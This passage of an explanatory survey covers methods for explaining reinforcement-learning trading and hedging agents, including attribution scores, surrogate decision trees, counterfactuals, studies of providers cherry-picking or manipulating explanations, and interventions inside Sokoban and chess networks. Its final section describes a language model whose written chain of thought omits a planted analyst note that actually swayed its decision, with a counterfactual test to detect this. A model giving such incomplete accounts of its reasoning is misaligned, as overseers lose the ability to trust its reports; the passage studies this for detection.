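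The agreement among the first three methods is less reassuring because all of them compare the input with some baseline. They could also rank the top features differently. For the DDPG agent, SHAP and GradientSHAP had a rank correlation of only 0.09 across the features in both top-20 lists.

If the scores are faithful, hiding the highest-ranked inputs should make the agent's actions harder to predict than hiding random ones, and hiding the lowest-ranked inputs should make little difference. Portelli tested this with a simple logistic model trained to predict whether each agent would buy, hold or sell overall. The table gives that model's accuracy, averaged over different numbers of hidden inputs.

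| Agent | Nothing hidden | Highest-ranked hidden | Random inputs hidden | Lowest-ranked hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 44.4% | 44.9% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| PPO | 54.0% | 42.9% | 50.4% | 54.1% |
| DDPG | 50.8% | 51.5% | 49.6% | 53.2% |
| TD3 | 47.6% | 51.8% | 46.1% | 51.3% |

Only PPO clearly shows the expected pattern. For DDPG and TD3, hiding the inputs with the highest SHAP scores did less damage than hiding random ones. The logistic model was right only about half the time to begin with, so the problem may be the model and not the scores. Either way, the test gives little support to the scores for three of the four agents.

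### Reading a tree that is right half the time

Portelli also fitted a small decision tree, with 12 to 15 endpoints, to each agent. The tree predicts a single label rather than the thirty individual trades. Portelli calculated this label by averaging the agent's thirty outputs and rounding the result to −1 (sell), 0 (hold) or 1 (buy). Fidelity is the share of the 251 test days on which the tree's label matches the agent's.

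| Agent | Tree's fidelity | Share of days with the most common action | Errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 48.6% | 33.9% | 22% |
| PPO | 56.2% | 35.5% | 32% |
| DDPG | 58.2% | 34.7% | 36% |
| TD3 | 57.0% | 45.4% | 21% |

The last column shows the share of errors that the tree avoids compared with always guessing the agent's most common action. The trees do better than this guess, but on 129 of the 251 days, a trader who follows the A2C tree's branches arrives at an action the agent didn't take. Even when the tree gives the right action, the agent may have taken it for a different reason.

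The label also hides individual trades. If an agent buys fifteen stocks at full strength and sells the other fifteen at full strength, its outputs average to zero and the label is "hold", even though the agent traded every stock. The trees therefore don't show why the agent bought Apple or sold Boeing.

Two other details in the thesis are reasons to doubt the trees. The data used to fit them has exactly the same proportions of buy, hold and sell as the test year, which suggests that Portelli fitted and scored the trees on the same days. If so, their fidelity would probably be lower on new days. The trees also conflict with the attribution scores. Five inputs account for 100 per cent of the importance in the trees, so the Bollinger bands, which scored highly with SHAP, have none. In PPO's tree, 60 per cent of the importance goes to turbulence, a measure of how unusual recent price moves are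 across the market.

Such a tree is most useful for suggesting tests. If PPO's tree switches from "buy" to "hold" at a certain level of turbulence, a developer can run PPO above and below that level to see whether its trades change too. Until someone runs this test, we know only that the threshold holds for the tree.

### Turning the policy into a rule

Fidelity counts every day equally, although some decisions matter far more than others. If the keep-or-sell agent's gap is 0.1, a surrogate that picks the wrong action loses little, but if the gap is 3 it loses a lot. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, build this into the fitting. They use the advantage of an action,

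A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of following the original policy from state s. They fit a linear policy that scores well on the original agent's advantages and also stays close to its action probabilities.

Dispoto and colleagues applied this to an agent that trades one unit of an asset at a time, using data on the orders waiting in the market. Ordinary importance scores were high for most of the inputs and revealed no clear strategy. The linear policy came down to one rule: buy if the quantity waiting to buy at the best price is larger than the quantity waiting to sell, and sell short if it is smaller. A trader can read a counterfactual straight from this rule. With 500 units waiting to buy and 400 to sell, the agent buys, but it would have sold short if fewer than 400 units had been waiting to buy. This case was easy because trading was free, so they needed only the first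 round of training, which in effect teaches the agent to predict the next price change. Their method also needs a list of separate actions, and they leave continuous ones to future work.

Zernikov (2026), in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, explains a continuous policy by comparing it with a formula that traders already know. The agent hedges call options on the S&P 500 index by selling the index short, and the Black–Scholes formula gives a delta, the amount of the index to sell per option. In every test year from 2015 to 2023, the agent sold less than this amount on average, by 0.01 to 0.05 units per option. Zernikov's explanation is that a smaller hedge is enough because expected volatility usually rises when the index falls, which supports the option's price.

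This explanation also predicts when the policy should fail, and the policy did fail under those conditions. In 2022, the index and the option fell together in 55 per cent of the daily intervals, and rising volatility did little to offset the losses. In those intervals, the agent's hedge recovered 92 per cent of the option's loss, compared with about 101 per cent for Black–Scholes. An explanation that predicts failures is much more convincing than a ranking of inputs.

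Zernikov then searched for short formulas that reproduce the agent's correction and traded them on later data. The formulas kept much of the agent's advantage over Black–Scholes and had the same weakness in difficult years. Tests of fidelity have to be strict, because even a close copy of a policy can earn a different reward. In an intermediate step, a smoothed copy earned a significantly higher reward than the original policy in three of the nine years, although their hedge ratios differed by only 0.006 on average and had a correlation above 0.997 in every year.

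Another option is to avoid the neural network from the start. In *X Hedging*, Aaslund, Berge and colleagues (2026) train a set of decision trees for each trading date and add up their outputs to get the hedge. In simulated markets this did about as well as deep hedging, and it held up better with a tenth of the training data. The only input is the share price, so anyone can plot the whole policy for a given date as a curve and see how the hedge would have differed at another price. But the policy moves in steps, and Aaslund and colleagues smooth the curves they display, so a reader who uses a curve to find the price at which the hedge changes could get it slightly wrong.

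Credit limits and trade execution have received much less attention. *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning* (2025) reports importance scores for a model that recommends limit increases, but the model learns from labelled examples rather than by RL. There appears to be no published explanation of an RL agent that sets credit limits or executes trades, although banks already use RL for execution.

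### How close the literature comes to a counterfactual

In August 2026, Gajcin and colleagues wrote that researchers had so far applied counterfactual explanations in RL only to simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. The work on finance is consistent with this. The only counterfactuals in Portelli's thesis come from a language model, which receives a record of the decision and is asked to imagine that one input was higher or lower. The model cannot run the policy to check its answer.

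*From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) describes a method that reruns a trained allocation model with one input scaled up or down, or set to its average, and leaves the model itself unchanged. The difference in the portfolio shows what that input was worth. The method isn't specific to RL, and it doesn't look for the smallest change that would produce a chosen portfolio weight. The altered inputs also don't have to describe a market that could exist.

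Zernikov's comparison with Black–Scholes comes closest to a counterfactual outcome, though he presents it as a performance test. With trading costs at zero, the profit on one day is

change in option price − δ × change in index

where δ is the size of the hedge. Suppose the agent chose 0.44, Black–Scholes would have chosen 0.49, and the index fell by 40 points. The larger hedge would have earned 0.05 × 40 = 2 points more on that day, with the same prices and the same luck. No simulator is necessary, provided the hedge is too small to move the index.

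### Obstacles in market data

A counterfactual state is harder to produce, partly because an agent's inputs come from the same prices. Suppose a share's Bollinger bands, which lie two standard deviations either side of the average price, are at 98 and 102. The average is then 100 and the standard deviation 1. If a search lowers only the bottom band to 96, the average has to be 99 and the standard deviation 1.5. That requires different prices over the past 20 days, which would normally change the other indicators too.

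The keep-or-sell agent has the same problem with only two inputs. If last month's return had been 4.2 per cent instead of 2, with volatility still at 30, the gap would have been 0.1 and the agent would have kept the share. Suppose both inputs are calculated from 20 daily returns. Adding 0.11 points to every day raises the month's return to 4.2 per cent and leaves volatility unchanged. Adding all 2.2 points to one otherwise average day raises volatility to about 31, so the gap becomes −0.09 and the agent still sells. "If the return had been 4.2 per cent" is therefore incomplete without the daily changes that produced that return. A search that changes prices and recalculates the indicators would avoid impossible combinations.

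Portfolio weights pose a different problem because they shift slightly with almost any input and must add up to 100 per cent. If an agent holds 20 per cent in Apple and 16 per cent each in cash and four other shares, including Visa, raising Apple to 25 per cent means taking 5 percentage points from the other holdings. The meaning of the explanation depends on whether those points come from cash or from Visa.

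A correct explanation of one decision applies less well to the next when the market regime changes. Portelli's tree for PPO matched the agent on 62 per cent of days in rising markets and 49 per cent in sideways ones, with too few days in falling markets to give a figure. A similar past month, chosen to make a counterfactual realistic, may also come from a period when volatility and prices were related differently.

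A counterfactual about prices can help a trader predict what the agent will do, but it is no use as advice on what to change, since nobody can set the state of the market. For such advice, she needs a counterfactual about a risk limit, a cap on position size or the existing holdings.

### What a counterfactual for a portfolio weight has to specify

A usable explanation would need to state at least the following:

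- the date, the version of the policy and the portfolio it held
- which weight changes, by how much, and which holdings or cash make up the difference
- which prices or other raw inputs change, over which days, and which stay fixed
- how the remaining inputs respond, including whether other shares move too
- how often something similar has happened, and in what kind of market
- the weights that the real policy chooses when someone runs it on the altered state.

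Here is an invented example of a counterfactual explanation. On 3 March the agent put 20 per cent of the portfolio in Apple, whose price had stayed flat over the previous five days. If Apple had risen by 1 per cent on each of those days, with the other shares' prices and the number of shares held unchanged, the agent would have put 26 per cent there and taken the extra 6 percentage points from cash. In 3 of the past 500 weeks, Apple has had such a run while the other four shares barely moved.

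The trader can see from the last sentence that the example is unusual. Technology shares tend to rise together, and if the other four had risen too, the agent might have put only 22 per cent in Apple. Both figures could correctly describe the policy, but she would need the second to predict what the agent will do in an ordinary rally.

A client might ask instead what the extra 6 points would have earned. If Apple rose by 3 per cent the next day and cash earned nothing, they would have earned 0.06 × 3 = 0.18 per cent of the portfolio, before costs and assuming the purchase didn't move the price. Over a longer period, the explanation also has to include the agent's later decisions, because the agent would start the following day with a different portfolio.

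## Does a counterfactual reveal why the policy acted?

A valid counterfactual shows how a policy responds to two inputs, the real one and the altered one. It doesn't show what rule the policy follows in other states, how its network computes an action, or why the market moved afterwards. Testing more inputs can narrow down the rule. Researchers have to change signals inside the network to learn about the computation, and the most detailed such work is on game-playing agents.

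### What two runs of the policy establish

The explanation "The agent would have kept the share if volatility had been 24 per cent" rests on two runs of the policy, one with volatility at 30 per cent and one with it at 24. Anyone with access to the policy can repeat both runs, and if the results match, the explanation is completely faithful to what the policy does in those two cases. Portelli's decision trees don't meet even this limited standard, because they often disagreed with the trading agents. A language model that writes a reason without running the policy can't be relied on to meet it either.

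Calling the change the smallest possible is a stronger claim, because it also means that no closer state would change the policy's action. An exhaustive search such as Elashkin and Grumberg's can establish this, but a method that returns the first good candidate it finds cannot.

Neither run uses the share's price after the sale, so the two outputs would have been the same whether the share later rose or fell. If it falls 10 per cent in the following month, the counterfactual doesn't show that high volatility caused the fall or that the agent predicted it.

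The runs also don't show how the agent computes its action. Suppose a programmer records the keep-or-sell agent's action for every combination of return and volatility, to one decimal place, and builds a second agent that looks up the action in this table. The two agents have the same counterfactuals throughout the table, but only the original calculates an expected return and a risk penalty. A developer who wants a less cautious agent can therefore change one number in the original, but would have to rewrite thousands of entries in the table.

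### From one decision to a rule

When last month's return is 2 per cent, the original agent and the cruder agent that ignores returns both switch at a volatility of 25. A user who varied the volatility at that return would find no difference between them.

The difference appears when the return changes. With return m and volatility v, the original agent sells when

v > 20 + 2.5m

so its threshold rises with the return, while the cruder agent's stays at 25. At a return of 6 per cent, the original agent's threshold is 35, which is why it keeps the share at a volatility of 30 when the cruder agent sells. At a return of −2 per cent, the threshold is 15, so with volatility at 20 the original agent sells and the cruder one keeps. Across returns from −4 to 8 per cent and volatilities from 10 to 40, the agents choose differently in exactly a quarter of the range. A trader who mistook "below 25" for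 the original agent's rule would often predict the wrong action.

A second counterfactual, about the return, distinguishes the two agents, because no return would have made the cruder agent keep the share. If the trader also knows that the original agent's boundary between keeping and selling is a straight line, its two tipping points determine that line. Volatility on the line rises from 25 to 30 as the return rises from 2 to 4, so the slope is 2.5. An agent with 38 inputs and a linear boundary would require 38 tipping points. A neural network's boundary can bend between any two points, so no fixed number of tipping points determines it.

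*BXRL* suggests explaining recurring behaviour instead, because an explanation of a single action may overfit the circumstances of one episode. Its example is a music service that plays "The Final Countdown" in response to 10 per cent of all requests. Each choice may be fine on its own, and the fault is visible only in the pattern. *BXRL* therefore defines a behaviour as a number calculated from the policy, usually an average over a fixed set of states. For "sells in volatile markets", the number could be the proportion of states with volatility above 25 in which the agent sells. Over the range used above, it is 100 per cent for the cruder agent and 75 per cent for the original. This distinguishes the agents and identifies the habit to explain, but it doesn't explain why either agent sells.

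### Many right answers, and who chooses among them

The original agent's sale has at least two correct explanations, one about volatility and one about the return, and decisions by larger models have many more. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares ten counterfactual algorithms on one case in a credit data set and finds that their explanations vary widely. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) reports that even very similar methods can give significantly different explanations, and that there are no clear guidelines for judging them beyond checking that they are valid.

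The usual response is to show the user several counterfactuals. In *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) review methods that return a varied set, and argue that such a set may suit needs the user hasn't stated. It also tells a trader more about the policy, because each new counterfactual rules out some of the policies that fitted the earlier ones. But the set has to vary the features she wants to understand. If she learns only that the agent would have kept the share at volatilities of 24, 23 and 22, she learns nothing about how it treats returns.

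Choosing one explanation is more serious when the firm gains from the choice. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender who tells a rejected woman that she needed a higher income and two more years of work. This is true, but the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations that change the fewest features, and by that standard it should have given her the second explanation, which changes only her sex. Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if the same procedure produced another that ranks higher by the provider's own criterion.

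They then tested whether an auditor could catch an imaginary provider that secretly avoided any explanation mentioning sex, marital status or family relationship. They used a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) and ran a standard counterfactual program with ten random seeds. When the provider claimed to return the closest counterfactual, the auditor could rerun the code and see that closer ones existed. When it instead claimed to change the fewest features, the first ten cases revealed nothing because so many candidates tied. The auditor needed 100 cases to find eight in which the provider had broken its own rule.

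Averages were even less useful for detecting manipulation. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, with and without the ban on sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the explanations produced under the ban changed fewer features on average, so the cherry-picked set looked better than the unrestricted one. A provider can also inspect all the candidate explanations first and then announce a criterion that favours the one it prefers. Publishing the code doesn't prevent this, so Hinns and colleagues recommend reproducible, standardised procedures over trying to detect manipulation later.

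A similar conflict could arise in trading. Suppose a bank's execution agent takes the bank's own holdings as an input, and sells more slowly for a client when the bank is selling the same share. The bank could truthfully explain a slow order by citing volatility, without mentioning its holdings. A rule fixed in advance could require the bank to give the nearest counterfactual for each group of inputs, including its own holdings. The client would then at least notice if one were missing.

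### Realistic states can mislead too

Gajcin and Dusparic warn that counterfactuals with unrealistic changes can waste people's time and erode their trust. A trading agent's output in an impossible market is a fact about its policy, but it may be of little use for understanding ordinary trading, because the agent was never trained on such a market. Many methods therefore accept only plausible states.

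This has a drawback, because a plausible state combines facts about the policy with facts about the market. In the earlier causal model, volatility falls by one point for each point the return rises, so v = 32 − m. The cruder agent keeps the share only when volatility is below 25, which in this market happens when the return is above 7 per cent. The counterfactual "The agent would have kept the share if last month's return had been 8 per cent" is therefore valid and realistic. Most traders would conclude from it that the agent uses returns, although the agent uses only volatility.

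To find out whether the policy uses the return, the trader has to change the return while holding volatility at 30, even if such a month is rare. She has to let volatility change with the return if she wants to predict what the agent will do after a better month. The explanation should state which method was used.

To probe the policy's logic, Elashkin and Grumberg include states the agent could never reach. In one small grid world, the agent's robustness region contained only 2 states at one position and 16 at another, so almost any small change at the first position would have altered its action. A plausibility filter might have hidden some of this fragility. In finance, a tiny change to one entry in a covariance matrix may not correspond to any real market, but a data error could still produce it, and the developer needs to know if it would flip a trade.

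### When the explanation changes but the rule does not

A small difference in the inputs can change which feature the nearest counterfactual alters, even when the search is exact. Suppose an agent sells only if volatility is at least 25 per cent and last month's return is below 4 per cent. The return is 2 per cent, and the standard deviations are 15 points for volatility and 4 for the return, as before. Raising the return to 4 takes half a standard deviation. If volatility is 32, lowering it to just under 25 takes about 0.47 standard deviations, so the explanation is about volatility. If volatility is 33, the same change takes about 0.53, so the explanation is about the return. A trader who compares the two sales might think the agent had a new reason, although its rule is the same. Showing both changes and their sizes would prevent this.

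With a neural network, the search itself can cause the jump. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed that a slight change to the starting input can lead common search methods to a very different answer, and that a dishonest model owner could exploit this. On loan data, they trained models whose explanations seemed to require about as much of men as of women. After a slight change to the men's data, the same search found much easier ways for the men to qualify. The models were about as accurate as an ordinary one, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the manipulation.

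Running the real policy on each counterfactual would not expose this trick, because the explanations are valid even though the search misses closer ones. Slack and colleagues found that manipulation became harder when they added noise to the search's starting point, let the search change fewer inputs or used a smaller model, though noise and smaller models could reduce accuracy. An exhaustive search would also remove the weakness where there are few enough states to check.

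Retraining can make a correct explanation out of date. If it raises the keep-or-sell agent's risk weight from 0.2 to 0.25, the tipping point at a return of 2 per cent falls from 25 to 24. The agent would now sell at a volatility of 24.5, where it used to keep the share.

Researchers have mostly studied this problem for loans, where an applicant may follow the advice for months and then face an updated model. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) presents a method for finding changes that a group of plausible models would accept on average. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes another method, which returns a region of valid counterfactuals instead of a single point. If the keep-or-sell agent's risk weight could end up anywhere between 0.16 and 0.25, its tipping point would lie between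 24 and 26.25, and "any volatility below 24" would be right for every version of the agent.

The protection depends on correctly guessing how the model will change. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) compares six methods designed to withstand model changes and two ordinary ones across eight kinds of change. Their ranking depends on the kind of change, and guarantees against small parameter changes provide little assurance about full retraining. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) points out that even a robust explanation can become outdated when a model is updated repeatedly, and proposes repairing old explanations as the model changes.

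An explanation of a past trade doesn't need this protection. It should describe the version that made the trade, and "below 25" describes that version more exactly than "below 24". The bank can keep a copy of each version and name the one it is explaining. The more cautious range is useful for predicting the next version's trades.

### Testing stories about game-playing agents

People usually turn explanations into stories about what an agent has learned, such as "it is avoiding risk". *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed stories that researchers had based on saliency maps, covering 46 claims from 11 papers. Saliency maps are a visual form of feature attribution. They are heat maps that highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only 3 came with further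 experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

Atrey and colleagues tested three of their own explanations by intervening on Atari games. Saliency methods typically blur or mask part of the image, which can produce one that the game would never generate. The researchers instead changed the game's underlying state, for example by moving objects, and used the game to render a new image.

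In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. According to a popular story, agents learn to aim at tunnels. The heat map highlighted a tunnel, but the highlighting depended on where the tunnel was. It became weaker on the left and stronger on the right when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, and it did not reappear around the mirrored tunnel when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle.

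The second game, *Amidar*, resembles *Pac-Man*. The heat map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, mostly because the agent died earlier, but the highlighting on the score hardly changed. The experiment showed that the agent's play depended on the displayed score, which the map could only suggest, and that the map didn't indicate how much a change would reduce the reward.

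The last explanation was that the agent watched for nearby enemies so it could avoid them. Across 1,000 frames, the highlighting on an enemy had little connection with its distance from the agent, and moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on the highlighting.

The *Breakout* and enemy tests measured the heat map, not the agent's actions. They show that the map is poor evidence for the stories, but not that the stories are false. The agent may well aim at tunnels. The experiments used only one kind of agent, so the exact results may not carry over to others, but the testing method does.

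Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which concept matters, what the agent has learned about it and what behaviour should follow, so that an experiment can prove the claim wrong. They also recommend changing the input in ways that preserve the concept. In finance, a two-for-one stock split is such a change, because it doubles the number of shares and halves the price, leaving the value of the investor's holding the same. An agent that responds only to returns and risk should trade the same amount of money after its price history and holdings are adjusted for the split. If it doesn't, it also depends on the price level or the number of shares, even if its attribution scores look sensible. De la Rica Escudero and colleagues' portfolio agent would be a good candidate for this test because its explanations point to individual share prices.

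### Changing the network instead of the input

Even a perfect set of input tests can't distinguish the original keep-or-sell agent from the lookup table. That requires intervening between the input and the action. A neural network passes information between layers as numbers called activations. Researchers can change some activations while keeping the input the same and see whether the action changes.

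Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A bad push can make the puzzle impossible to finish, so planning ahead helps. But its training gave the agent no explicit model of the game to plan with.

The researchers first trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from the agent's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the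 agent was still working out a plan.

A probe can detect a plan that the agent never uses, so the researchers also tried to change the plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers then added numbers from the probe to the agent's activations to remove the short route from the plan and start the long one. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route when the numbers came from the trained probe and when they came from an untrained, random one.

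| Layer changed | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In this experiment, the short route was still open and visible on the board, but the agent took the long way round because its internal plan had changed. Blocking the short route with a wall would also have sent it the long way, but would have shown only that the agent responds to walls. However, the random probes used for comparison sometimes redirected the agent too, and their results varied a great deal.

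Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked more closely at the same type of agent and found that it stores its plan in particular channels, each a grid with one number per square. When they repeatedly wiped the memory of the 59 channels that held routes, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Wiping the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent, while wiping a random 37 of the route channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent. They also found that probes picked up signals that accompany the plan without affecting it. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement produced a chosen alternative action 53.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent when editing with an earlier probe.

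Taufeeque and colleagues' account of why the agent prefers short routes shows what input tests can miss. The network extends all the candidate routes a few squares at a time. The shorter one usually connects a box to its target first, and then suppresses the others. The researchers used this finding to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They found no comparison of route lengths in the route channels, though that would be the obvious explanation, since every step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. Tests on ordinary puzzles would not have ruled out that explanation, because comparing lengths would also lead the agent to prefer short routes.

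### A right answer that never reaches the output

Researchers have found a chess network that computes the right move and then plays a different one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports evidence that the network that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero processes positions up to seven moves ahead, although how much it uses them depends on the type of puzzle.

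Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer preferred the correct move but the final output was wrong. In 97 per cent of them, the network's estimate of the winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. The reward does not explain the errors either, because when the researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, it favoured the correct move in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles.

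The later layers tended to favour safer moves, but most of the solutions were sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network responded less to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment also led the network to solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before, and to fail 129 that it had been getting right. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so some of the improvement probably came from generally bolder play. The layer-by-layer readings are better evidence that the network had found the right move. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they ran the causal tests on only one network and don't know exactly how it implements its preference for safety.

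An input test could not have revealed any of this, because the network outputs the same wrong move whether it fails to find the right move or finds it and rejects it. The remedies may differ, since a network that never finds the move has to learn something new, while one that rejects it may only need a weaker preference for safety. A trading agent that holds a share through a crash might have either problem.

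Interventions on activations share some weaknesses with counterfactual inputs. The network might never produce the edited activations, just as an altered market may be impossible. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) notes that the choice of replacement value can change the conclusion, and therefore uses six kinds of intervention. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) copies activations from one board position to another inside a language model trained with RL. As a control, it also copies activations from an unrelated board, and the model then plays that board's move in only 12 of 100 cases. The main effect is therefore unlikely to come from simply disrupting the network.

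The same kind of test would work on a trading agent, though none of these experiments involves one. If a developer sets the keep-or-sell agent's risk penalty to zero while the volatility input stays at 30, the gap rises from −1 to 1 and the agent keeps the share. The lookup table has no penalty to remove. In a neural network, the developer would have to find activations that rise and fall with risk, then reduce them without changing the price inputs and compare the effect with that of random edits of the same size. If the agent buys more of the risky shares only after the targeted edit, the network probably uses those activations as a measure of risk. If nothing changes, they may only correlate with the decision, not influence it.

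Such tests require access to the network's parameters. A client or outside auditor who can only submit inputs and see the trades would have to rely on the bank to run the tests and report the results honestly.

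## Can a language model explain the agent in words?

The methods described so far produce numbers, charts and lists of changes, which a client may struggle to read. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can turn them into sentences. The explanation can be as accurate as the simulation if the model runs the agent to find the answer, but a model that only reads a summary of the agent's behaviour may guess what the summary leaves out. Researchers also test language models that make the financial decision themselves, and the reasons these models write can omit something that changed the decision.

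### Turning a question into a simulation

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, let people question an RL agent in ordinary English. Their agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, and it earns reward by keeping the two lower tanks at target levels. Suppose a user asks what would have happened with pump 1 set to 2.5 volts for a certain period. The system answers in four steps:

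1. A language model called the coordinator chooses a suitable function from a list and fills in the pump, the voltage and the period.
2. The function forces that voltage in the simulator, then returns control to the original policy.
3. The program plots the simulated water levels and rewards next to the original ones.
4. A language model called the explainer describes the plots, using background information about the tanks.

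COViz does something similar with a forced action, but here the action can last for many steps. If no function fits the question, the coordinator has to return an error.

Users can also ask for a style of behaviour, such as "more conservative". The coordinator translates the phrase into a number α, and the function computes new actions b from the original actions a:

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − bₜ₋₁)

With α below 1, the new actions follow the original ones more slowly. This is a sensible meaning of "conservative" for a pump but could be the wrong one for a portfolio. If an agent sold its entire 30 per cent holding of a share in a crash, the "conservative" version with α at 0.3 would still hold 21 per cent after one step and 14.7 per cent after two. Most investors would call that riskier, so the explanation should include the definition of "conservative" that the system used.

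Finally, a user can propose a different policy, such as a simple on-off switch for the pumps. One language model writes the code, another checks that it does what the user asked, and a third suggests corrections when something goes wrong.

Kim and colleagues tested the coordinator on 90 questions. With GPT-4.1 and a few worked examples in the prompt, it chose the right type of function 97.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88.7 per cent with the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-4.1 also filled in all the details correctly. Most of the mistakes involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one function could have handled.

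Writing new policies was harder. Kim and colleagues requested ten policies, repeated the test seven times and allowed up to ten attempts at each policy. The system often got stuck on the same error when it ran without the model that suggests corrections. Adding that model reduced both the number of attempts and the failure rate.

These figures measure whether the system ran the right simulation, not whether the text described it correctly. The researchers discuss a few examples of the text. In one, the water level in a tank briefly moved away from its new target, and the user asked what would have happened if the agent had done the opposite. The simulation showed that this would have helped the first tank immediately but made the same problem worse in the second. The written explanation correctly linked the two effects to the pumps the tanks share.

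The same design would suit the keep-or-sell agent. If a user asked whether the agent would have kept the share in a calmer market, the language model could run the policy with volatility at 24 per cent and report the result. A separate program could then extract the number from the sentence and run the policy again to check it.

### Writing from a record of the trade

Portelli gave language models a written record of each decision instead of access to the trading agent. The record contained the market indicators, the agent's action, the reward it earned, the attribution scores and the rules from the fitted decision tree. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Chat, explained 144 trading contexts, split equally between rising, falling and sideways markets. Each model wrote for both novices and experts.

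In the counterfactual version of the task, the model had to imagine a realistic rise or fall in one listed feature. Other versions added worked examples or a short history of the market to the plain request. Portelli then measured how often the explanations mentioned features that were not on the list for that decision:

h = unsupported feature mentions / all feature mentions

An explanation with 20 feature mentions, 2 of them unsupported, scores 10 per cent, and one with no feature mentions scores zero. The table gives the average score for each combination of model and audience.

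| Model and audience | Plain request | Counterfactual | Worked examples | Market history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, experts | 10.6% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, novices | 41.9% | 43.5% | 25.2% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4o, experts | 0.8% | 7.9% | 7.7% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o, novices | 3.5% | 14.7% | 9.3% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 Chat, experts | 3.7% | 14.1% | 1.3% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5 Chat, novices | 4.4% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 25.9% |

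Asking for a counterfactual raised the rate in all six pairings. This is unsurprising, because the record describes what happened and the model has to guess the rest. Compared with the plain request, worked examples also raised the rate in four of the six pairings and market history raised it in five, although Portelli writes that both tend to reduce it. Some of the increase may come from the measure itself, because a term that a model repeats from the market history could count as unsupported if it isn't on the list for the decision.

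The rate also misses the errors that matter most in a counterfactual. For example, "If volatility had been lower, the agent would have sold more" scores zero as long as volatility is on the list, even if the agent would have bought. Portelli acknowledges that the rate does not detect wrong numbers, directions or causes. An explanation that matches the record perfectly can still be wrong about the agent, because the record includes rules from trees that often disagreed with the agent.

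A second measure checks whether the tone of an explanation matches the direction of the return. This rewards hindsight, because the language model knew the return but the agent did not when it acted. A model that praises every profitable trade and criticises every losing one would score well without explaining anything. Some combinations scored almost perfectly on this measure despite a moderate rate of unsupported mentions.

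### When the language model makes the decision

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers use RL to train them to reason well. The chain of thought may leave out things that influenced the model's decision, even though it looks like a direct account.

A counterfactual test can show whether a language model's written reason leaves out something that changed its decision. Suppose the model receives the keep-or-sell agent's inputs, along with a note that a well-known analyst recommends selling. The model sells and writes that volatility is too high. A researcher then removes the note, leaves volatility at 30 per cent and runs the model again. If it now keeps the share, the note changed the decision and the written reason was incomplete.

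One pair of runs is not enough if the model's answers vary. If a model sells 70 per cent of the time on the same inputs, two runs on those inputs will give different answers 42 per cent of the time. The researcher therefore has to compare many runs or use settings that remove most of the randomness.

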